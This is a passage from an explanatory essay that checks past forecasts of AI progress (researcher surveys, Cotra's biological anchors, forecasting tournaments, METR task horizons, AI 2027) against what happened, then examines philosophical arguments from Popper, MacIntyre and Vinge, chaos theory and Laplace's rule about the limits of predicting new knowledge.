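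## Forecasts of artificial intelligence and what happened

Cost curves can't show when something will be invented. Even so, people have been predicting for more than half a century when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future. But in recent years forecasters have also predicted many smaller steps in AI, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

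### Dates for human-level AI since 1972

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right, since it had not arrived by 2022. RAND's automation panel had been much too optimistic in 1964. Its median forecast for a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test was 1990.

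Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Forecasters most often put it 15 to 25 years away. In a review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call this pattern "moving horizon" bias but caution that it rests on limited data. People who publish a date may also be unusually optimistic about the field. In one later survey, groups that specialised in AGI gave the earliest dates.

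A forecaster can reasonably keep pushing back the predicted date of AGI. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the date by which it had a 50% chance of arriving would always be 20 years away. But every year without AGI is some evidence that the yearly chance is lower than that, so a forecaster who said "20 years" in 1960 and again in 2010 probably gave too little weight to the 50 years in which it didn't arrive.

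Large surveys of AI researchers show a different pattern. The table combines results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) with the 2019 figure from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022).

| Year of survey | Even-chance date for human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
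| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys about 14 months apart. Researchers had shown no sign of expecting this. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, their combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

An older survey seems to have anticipated the change, though some of the difference in dates must come from the surveys' definitions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date of 2040–2050 for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, which set a harder test, requiring machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task.

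### All tasks or all occupations

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each person gave three year-probability pairs for a milestone. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when they could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the answers should have been close, but the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116, 69 years later.

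Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' forecasts differed. The second group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. Some people may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the first group was asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Researchers asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a combined answer of 17 years away. When others were asked how likely it was by certain fixed years, their combined estimate reached 50% after 34 years. The headline figure of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

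The 13-year shift is more trustworthy than the date, because Grace and colleagues used the same wording in both surveys. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but this did not appear to affect the answers much.

Definitions are easy to confuse even in careful work. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their review, then checked and revised it. Its discussion of the 69-year gap mistakenly applies Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to the question about tasks.

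### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to derive a date from the amount of computation that transformative AI might need. *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs. A central estimate is 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Use biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable machine. Someone aged 30 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning would take about 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the whole evolution of the brain might take 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes.
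3. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce the requirement.
4. Estimate how much computation the largest project will be able to afford each year, given cheaper hardware and bigger budgets.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Repeating this for many possible requirements gives a range of dates with probabilities.

If the growth is steady, the wait in years is

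T = log₁₀(R/C) / g

Here R is the computation required with today's algorithms, C is the amount used in today's largest training run, and g is the combined yearly progress in hardware, budgets and algorithms, measured in powers of ten. Suppose R is a million times C. If progress is tenfold every two years, g is 0.5 and the wait is 12 years. If it is tenfold every five years, g is 0.2 and the wait is 30 years. A requirement 1,000 times larger adds 6 years in the first case and 15 in the second.

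Cotra's central date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that computation and algorithms then improved faster than Cotra had assumed. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which makes g at least 0.6 even before counting better algorithms. Analysts who put recent data into models of this type get central dates around 2030.

The model's main strength was that its assumptions were visible, so people could replace the growth rates when they proved too low. Its date was also earlier than the one AI researchers gave in 2022, and the researchers later moved their estimates closer to it. But events have tested only the last three steps. Estimates of the brain's computation still differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues add that the model has had no systematic independent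 replication. A revised date of 2030 could therefore be wrong even if all its growth rates are now correct.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The surveys recorded people's opinions once, with no debate and no reward for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included debate and rewarded accuracy. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. These 169 people forecast threats to humanity over periods from a few years to the end of the century, and had four months to explain their reasons and persuade one another.

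The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters, according to the Longterm Wiki. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's mind. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs because a wrong forecast about 2100 wouldn't embarrass anyone soon. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

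Since the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they had participants predict one another's forecasts. Two forecasters objected in their newsletter, Predictions, that the long-range answers were more like an opinion poll. They also noted that 42% of the specialists belonged to the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. Both points limit what can be concluded from the 3% figure, but neither is evidence that the superforecasters' figure is better.

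Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have reached their resolution dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four outcomes in AI. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

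| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' predictions have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' have 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. But the four outcomes are closely related, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate failures.

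The specialists may have forecast AI more accurately because they were optimistic about their own field and it moved fast, rather than because they understood it better. In climate technology, specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

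Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend baseline.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute's newer project surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month, with new questions each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, in which experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

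In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The definition required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. To settle the question, more than half the panel would have to agree that such a system existed.

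The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that only 80% likely, and combining the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Drawing a straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but the unconditional median is clearly later than 2050.

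A more serious misunderstanding arose from a question that asked the panel to predict what percentage of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most of the panel would not. The institute has since corrected the wording.

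By 2026 the superforecasters expected about as much from AI as the experts did. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters gave a 31.5% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and the experts gave 35%. The panel's members and questions differ from the tournament's, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, AI progress over four years seems to have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together than four months of argument did.

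### What forecasters had expected in mathematics

AI has most clearly arrived earlier than forecast in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best AI scored about 5% on Tier 4 in July 2025. By September 2026 an OpenAI model had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" Only 23% of the panel's experts had predicted in 2025 that AI would come close to the maximum score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

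In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, and two sets of forecasters had considered that list:

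- **AI researchers in 2023** put the even-chance date for AI to solve a problem of this kind 27 years away, in about 2050. For proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, their date was about 2045.
- **The expert panel in 2025** gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

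The 2023 question required AI to work "without more input from humans", so a strict grader could reject the Riemann proof because Alpöge worked with Claude. That objection would be minor, given that the forecast date was 24 years after the proof. The panel's question allowed human help, and its 20% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.64. One unlikely event doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. The experts had also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter giving 30% or less.

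Even people who expected rapid progress in AI underestimated how quickly it would improve at mathematics. In January 2026 Cotra made five pairs of forecasts for the year. Each pair had an easier task, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing, and a harder one, at about 20%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews the forecasts as of mid-August. By then AI systems had got perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, which settled the easier mathematics forecast. The harder task was to produce a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. Cotra judged that AI had achieved this "in spirit", although some people doubted that AI could write up its results well enough.

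Results in the other categories were less dramatic. AI had beaten two Pokémon games. Cotra had given an 80% chance that it would organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, but she found no clear case of this. She had given a 20% chance that it would organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was nowhere near doing so. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

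### Task length and "AI 2027"

The research organisation METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The earlier rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and the newer one by about ten.

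Some forecasts of this measure have done well. Sarma and colleagues wrote that, if the recent acceleration continued, AI could handle week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027. At the current pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a 40-hour working week in about two months, in January 2027. Other forecasts were too cautious. In spring 2026 the panel's experts predicted that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November.

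These measurements are imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference equal to more than a year of progress even at the faster rate.

The same measure underlies much of the argument over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research, and AI capabilities then rise very quickly. At least one co-author expected slower progress than the scenario describes. Epoch AI reports that Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI was at one point around 2031.

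In November 2026 two writers compared the scenario with events and reached opposite conclusions. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* drew on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Zvi judged this pace to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

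Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do in real work. The evidence came from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's best figure.

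The evidence about growth is more mixed. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of tasks of two to four hours. In October, they succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates had more than doubled in seven months. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that task length grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply.

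Zvi and Naam could both be right, because a company's research can speed up greatly while its agents still fail at half their three-hour tasks. Neither comparison tests the most important part of the scenario, which is what happens after AI can do nearly all of the research. OpenAI says people are still central to its work.

### Capabilities and their effects

Forecasters of AI, like forecasters of other technologies, often confuse when a technology will arrive with when it will spread or affect society. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be correct. American factories, for example, began adopting electricity two to four decades before they got large productivity gains from it.

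The distinction helps to explain the results of a survey run by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. They had volunteered, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. The figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
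| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were fairly good, though the near-perfect one for FrontierMath benefited from late information. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24% on that test by the end of 2024. That was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before seeing the result.

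The two forecasts about effects were much worse. Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that AI companies achieved, but they expected three times as much public concern as there was. Forecasters therefore do not always exaggerate AI's economic importance. However, revenue is an early effect, because a customer can pay for AI without becoming more productive.

There is a stronger case that forecasts of productivity gains expected too much too soon. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Research on Danish workers found almost no effect on the wider economy by early 2024. Both results concern systems far weaker than today's, so they are poor evidence about what AI does now. The trial still shows that people who use a technology every day can misjudge its effect on their own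 work, which is a reason to distrust their forecasts of its effect on other people's work.

AI companies' own forecasts are often hard to score. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which no outcome could refute. In January 2026 he predicted that within one to two years models would work at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields. Recent AI results in mathematics make this more plausible for that field, but scoring the forecast would still require deciding which other fields count and who judges.

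Progress has also been uneven across types of work. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in those two areas and may not extend to others. In METR's November tests, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most jobs include some work that is harder to check, so a forecaster who extrapolates from mathematics to the whole economy could easily predict economic effects too early.

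### From three years to thirty

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions, which covered three years, does not help settle the dispute over AI risk in the next thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute compared that short-range accuracy with participants' estimates of long-range risks and found correlations close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

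Rival long-range views often imply similar short-range forecasts. Two people may both expect AI to pass every test in mathematics by 2028, though one thinks AGI will soon follow and the other thinks such tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful. If AI passes the tests, that won't show which of them is right. AI's failure to organise a wedding would be better evidence, but only if both had said beforehand when they expected AI to manage it.

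The results so far also make forecasters look more cautious than they may prove to be. In 2023, researchers gave 2050 as the date for solving a major mathematical problem, and an early success could show within three years that this was too late. Forecasts that were too optimistic take longer to detect. The same researchers gave even odds that a robot could wire a new house by about 2040, and if that takes until 2070, their forecast will still look reasonable for many years. A list of long-range AI forecasts that have already failed will therefore consist almost entirely of forecasts that were too slow.

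Trend extrapolation has done best over short periods, but it also can't simply be continued for thirty years. If METR's horizon kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates, AI would by 2056 be completing tasks that take a person trillions of years. The measure would lose its meaning long before then. A forecaster looking that far ahead has to judge when the trend will change or stop mattering, and a good record of extending it for three years is little evidence that she can.

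Sarma and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and computational models have all moved toward earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. But these methods are not independent, because the same new AI systems impress researchers, bettors and the people who choose the inputs to computational models. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

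More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, eight years after the tournament. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The specialists put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

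## Arguments that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Several philosophers have argued that predicting new knowledge is impossible in principle, so no better method could improve on the poor track record of past forecasts. Others argue that forecasting is limited because we cannot predict what minds greater than ours would do, because small events can have large effects, or because people react to forecasts. Each argument rules out some forecasts, but usually fewer than its supporters suggest.

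### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws from which we can predict the next stage of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, sets out the refutation Popper gave in its preface. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
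2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first step is hard to deny. Popper supported the second by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957, so it would not have been future knowledge.

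Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this makes the second step true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells a class that they won't know all the answers on an exam because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is a truism, and it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition of future knowledge doesn't show how much there will be or how much it will matter.

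Popper accepted that his short argument wasn't a proof, but believed he had one elsewhere. *futility of technology forecasting* (2008) traces that proof to his 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics, and he developed it in *The Open Universe* (1982). He concluded that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that works out today what it will conclude tomorrow has already reached that conclusion today. Popper applied this to groups of predictors too, and so concluded that a society cannot predict its own future knowledge.

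Even if the proof is sound, it only rules out predicting a result in full. Someone about to multiply two ten-digit numbers doesn't know the answer, but she knows it will have 19 or 20 digits. Cost forecasts work similarly. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules in 2030 without saying which manufacturing improvements would lower it. They assumed only that improvements would continue at about the same rate as before. The third step therefore holds only for the parts of history that depend on exactly what people discover.

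Popper said that his argument left room for some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions. This exception doesn't help technology forecasters much, since most of their forecasts are unconditional and concern things that new knowledge affects.

A weaker version of Popper's claim relies on experience instead of logic. People in the past failed to anticipate much of what was later discovered, and Mises Wire agrees that this will probably continue. But this version makes predictability a matter of degree, and we can measure that degree only by checking forecasts against what happened.

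### MacIntyre and the invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, so the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes, the hub and the axle. Nobody can now fulfil the prediction, because the forecaster has just invented the wheel. The reasoning is as follows:

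1. To predict an invention, a forecaster must say what it is.
2. To say what a radically new thing is, she must have the concept of it.
3. Working out that concept is the main part of inventing the thing.
4. Therefore, anyone who can predict a radically new invention has already invented it.

The third premise is plausible for the wheel, but it fails for inventions that are easier to imagine than to build. People described flying machines centuries before anyone flew an aeroplane. Mises Wire notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set.

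The first premise is also too strong, because a forecaster can say what an invention will do without saying what it is. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that then took four people. Her listeners could have checked this prediction without learning from it how to make a wheel.

A forecast of a capability can also be safer than a forecast of the method. Suppose researchers are trying five independent ways to build a machine, each with a 30% chance of working by 2050. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, even though any particular one will probably fail. But if all five depend on the same missing discovery, they are not independent, and the overall chance could be as low as 30%.

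MacIntyre's argument is much stronger for inventions that meet a need nobody has yet described. It also implies a difficulty with wording, since forecasters must describe future capabilities using present concepts, as RAND's experts did in 1964 when they imagined a "central" facility for stored information.

MacIntyre had earlier drawn a more drastic conclusion in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), which argues that social events cannot be explained scientifically because they lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires. Morrison rejected this position, under which there could never be any social science, in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972).

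*A Response to MacIntyre* (Taylor, 1972) agrees with much of MacIntyre's argument but gives a different reason for the unpredictability. How people understand themselves partly defines many human events. A strike, for example, requires workers who see themselves as a group with shared demands. If Taylor is right, a technology's social effects should be harder to predict than the technology itself, because people's ideas about themselves may change along with their tools. Wise did find that predictions of effects were less accurate, but there are simpler explanations, such as the number of other causes that influence those effects.

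### Minds greater than the forecaster's

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the term "singularity", argued that prediction would fail at a particular point. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence. A website of Ray Kurzweil's writings carries the essay as *What is the Singularity?*, with an introduction that summarises its central claim: no current model of reality is good enough to predict what happens afterwards. One can reconstruct the argument like this:

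1. To predict an agent's actions in detail, a forecaster must be able to work out which actions the agent will judge best.
2. Anyone who could do this for a greater mind could choose as well as that mind does.
3. People cannot choose as well as a superhuman mind.
4. Therefore, people cannot predict its actions in detail.
5. If such minds direct events, people cannot predict events.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argues that our inability to predict a greater mind's actions in detail doesn't make the outcome unpredictable. A club player can't predict a chess champion's moves, or she would play as well as the champion, but she can be almost certain that she will lose.

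Chess ratings show how accurate such predictions can be. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A forecaster can predict, without knowing any of the moves, that the stronger player should score 91% with a 400-point lead and 99% with an 800-point lead.

But the formula works because players share a known goal, the rules are fixed, and many earlier games have shown how a rating lead affects the chance of winning. To predict what a superhuman AI would achieve, a forecaster would need to know what it wanted and whether its goal was possible. She would have no record of similar cases. If several such AIs had conflicting goals, she would also need to know which was strongest.

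Someone who correctly predicts the winner of a game still can't predict most of the game, including how long it will last and which pieces will be left on the board. A similar gap in forecasts about AI would be serious if it included what happens to people. A forecaster might correctly expect an AI to succeed at making cheap energy but not foresee how the AI would affect a town near the power stations. Yudkowsky's reply therefore shows that Vinge's last step goes too far, but it doesn't show that we could predict the things people would care about most in life after superhuman AI.

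### When small causes defeat a forecast

The radical sceptics whom Tetlock describes have an argument that doesn't depend on new knowledge. Collins (2016), in *Why prediction is pointless*, quotes long passages on it from Tetlock's book. The argument is roughly this:

1. Small events can have large effects many years later.
2. Nobody can observe every small event accurately enough.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the distant future.

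One example, which Tetlock takes from the economist Deirdre McCloskey, is a simple model of a deer population:

x(t + 1) = βx(t)[1 − x(t)]

Here x is this year's population as a share of the maximum, and β determines how steeply the population grows and then falls. More deer produce more young, but they also exhaust the food supply and attract wolves. If β changes from 3.94 to 3.935, the population follows almost the same path for several years, but after 25 years the two paths separate completely.

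When β is 4, the case with the simplest mathematics, a small error in the starting population doubles each year on average. If the forecaster's initial measurement is off by one millionth of the maximum population, her forecast will be useless after about 20 years, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten years.

Some long-range forecasts still work in this model. From almost any starting point, the population averages half its maximum over the long run and is below a quarter of its maximum in one year out of three. Small causes prevent a forecaster from saying whether the deer population will be that low in 2100, but she can correctly give it a one-in-three chance.

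People who look for patterns in random events can predict them less accurately than if they always chose the most frequent outcome. Tetlock watched a class of Yale students compete with a rat to guess which side of a maze food would appear on. The food appeared at random, on the left 60% of the time. The rat kept choosing the left and was right about 60% of the time. The students looked for a pattern, chose each side about as often as food appeared there, and were right only about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

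Averages don't always settle at a predictable value, though. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. The early draws affect the final share most, so nobody can predict it before they happen.

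Some technologies may compete in a similar way. Tetlock describes *path-dependence* theorists who argue that an early lead can give a technology a decisive advantage, even if a rival would have been better in the long run. If this feedback is strong enough, a forecaster might be able to predict that one design will dominate but not which one.

Other systems counteract disturbances. In the early 1980s, some oil industry observers expected high prices to encourage people to use less oil and look for other supplies, which would bring prices down. They predicted that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, had already achieved its greatest successes. Tetlock judged that they had been right so far.

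How far ahead one can forecast therefore depends on whether disturbances in the system grow. In the deer model they grow exponentially, while in Farmer and Lafond's cost model each shock keeps its original size, so uncertainty grows more slowly. The gradual loss of accuracy that Tetlock and colleagues measured over 25 years looks more like the cost model, at least for the borders and nuclear programmes they studied.

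### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Deer don't read forecasts, but people do. A post on the blog The Underground Thomist argues that human behaviour would be impossible to predict with certainty even if prior causes determined all of it, because making a prediction changes the system. The argument can seem to lead to an endless regress:

1. People react to a published forecast, and their reaction changes the outcome.
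2. A forecaster who allows for this reaction must publish a different forecast.
3. People will react differently to the new forecast, so she must revise it again, and so on.
4. Therefore, no published forecast of human behaviour can be correct except by luck.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast can exist despite the reaction. Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts that year. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome after people react to it. If R is continuous and both p and R(p) stay within the same bounded range, there is at least one forecast p* for which

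R(p*) = p*

The proof is short when the forecast is a single number, p. The gap between the outcome, R(p), and the forecast is R(p) − p. This gap is at least zero when p is the lowest possible value, because the outcome can't be lower, and at most zero when p is the highest possible value, because the outcome can't be higher. Since the gap changes continuously with p, it must be zero for some p, and that forecast is correct.

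Suppose a government agency forecasts the percentage of jobs for nuclear engineers that will be vacant in 20 years. If it forecasts no shortage, few students train and 60% of the jobs are vacant. Each percentage point of forecast shortage attracts enough students to reduce the actual shortage by half a point:

R(p) = 60 − 0.5p

If the agency forecasts that 60% of the jobs will be vacant, 30% will be. If it forecasts 30%, the figure will be 45%. But if it forecasts 40%, the figure will be 40%. That forecast still affects what students do, but the agency has correctly allowed for the effect.

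A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. To calculate 40%, the agency had to know exactly how students would react. Trial and error might not work either. Suppose each point of forecast shortage reduces the actual shortage by 1.5 points, down to a minimum of zero, so that the correct forecast is 24%. If the agency starts with 20% and then publishes each outcome as its next forecast, the outcomes are 30%, 15%, 37.5% and 3.75%, and they soon swing between 0% and 60%. At a 20-year horizon, even the first four attempts would take 80 years.

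More than one forecast may also be self-fulfilling. Suppose drivers will buy hydrogen cars only if they expect enough other people to buy them. Either a forecast of almost no sales or one of very high sales could then prove correct, depending on which one people believed. The forecaster is therefore partly choosing the outcome, as are companies whose promises attract the money needed to keep them.

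If reactions to a forecast are not continuous, it may be impossible to publish a correct one. For example, a government might decide to restrict a technology if an official forecast puts its adoption at 50% or more. If adoption will be 80% without the restriction and 10% with it, any published forecast below 50% leads to 80% adoption and any other leads to 10%, so every published forecast is wrong. A private forecast could still be right, so the result concerns publication, not whether people's behaviour is predictable.

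### What Laplace's rule can settle

None of these arguments tells a forecaster what probability to give an invention whose method nobody knows. One option is to use only the length of time for which people have tried and failed. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, does this with three assumptions:

1. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success.
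2. Before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
3. None of the n trials so far has succeeded.

If the unknown chance is q, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of q gives 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m failures is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Given n failures so far, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

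1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

AI researchers often date their field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By 2026 they had gone 70 years without building AGI, so the rule gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, that it will arrive within the next ten. But the answer depends heavily on when the count starts:

| Start of the count | Years without AGI by 2026 | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
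| 1843, Ada Lovelace's notes on a proposed mechanical computer | 183 | 5% |
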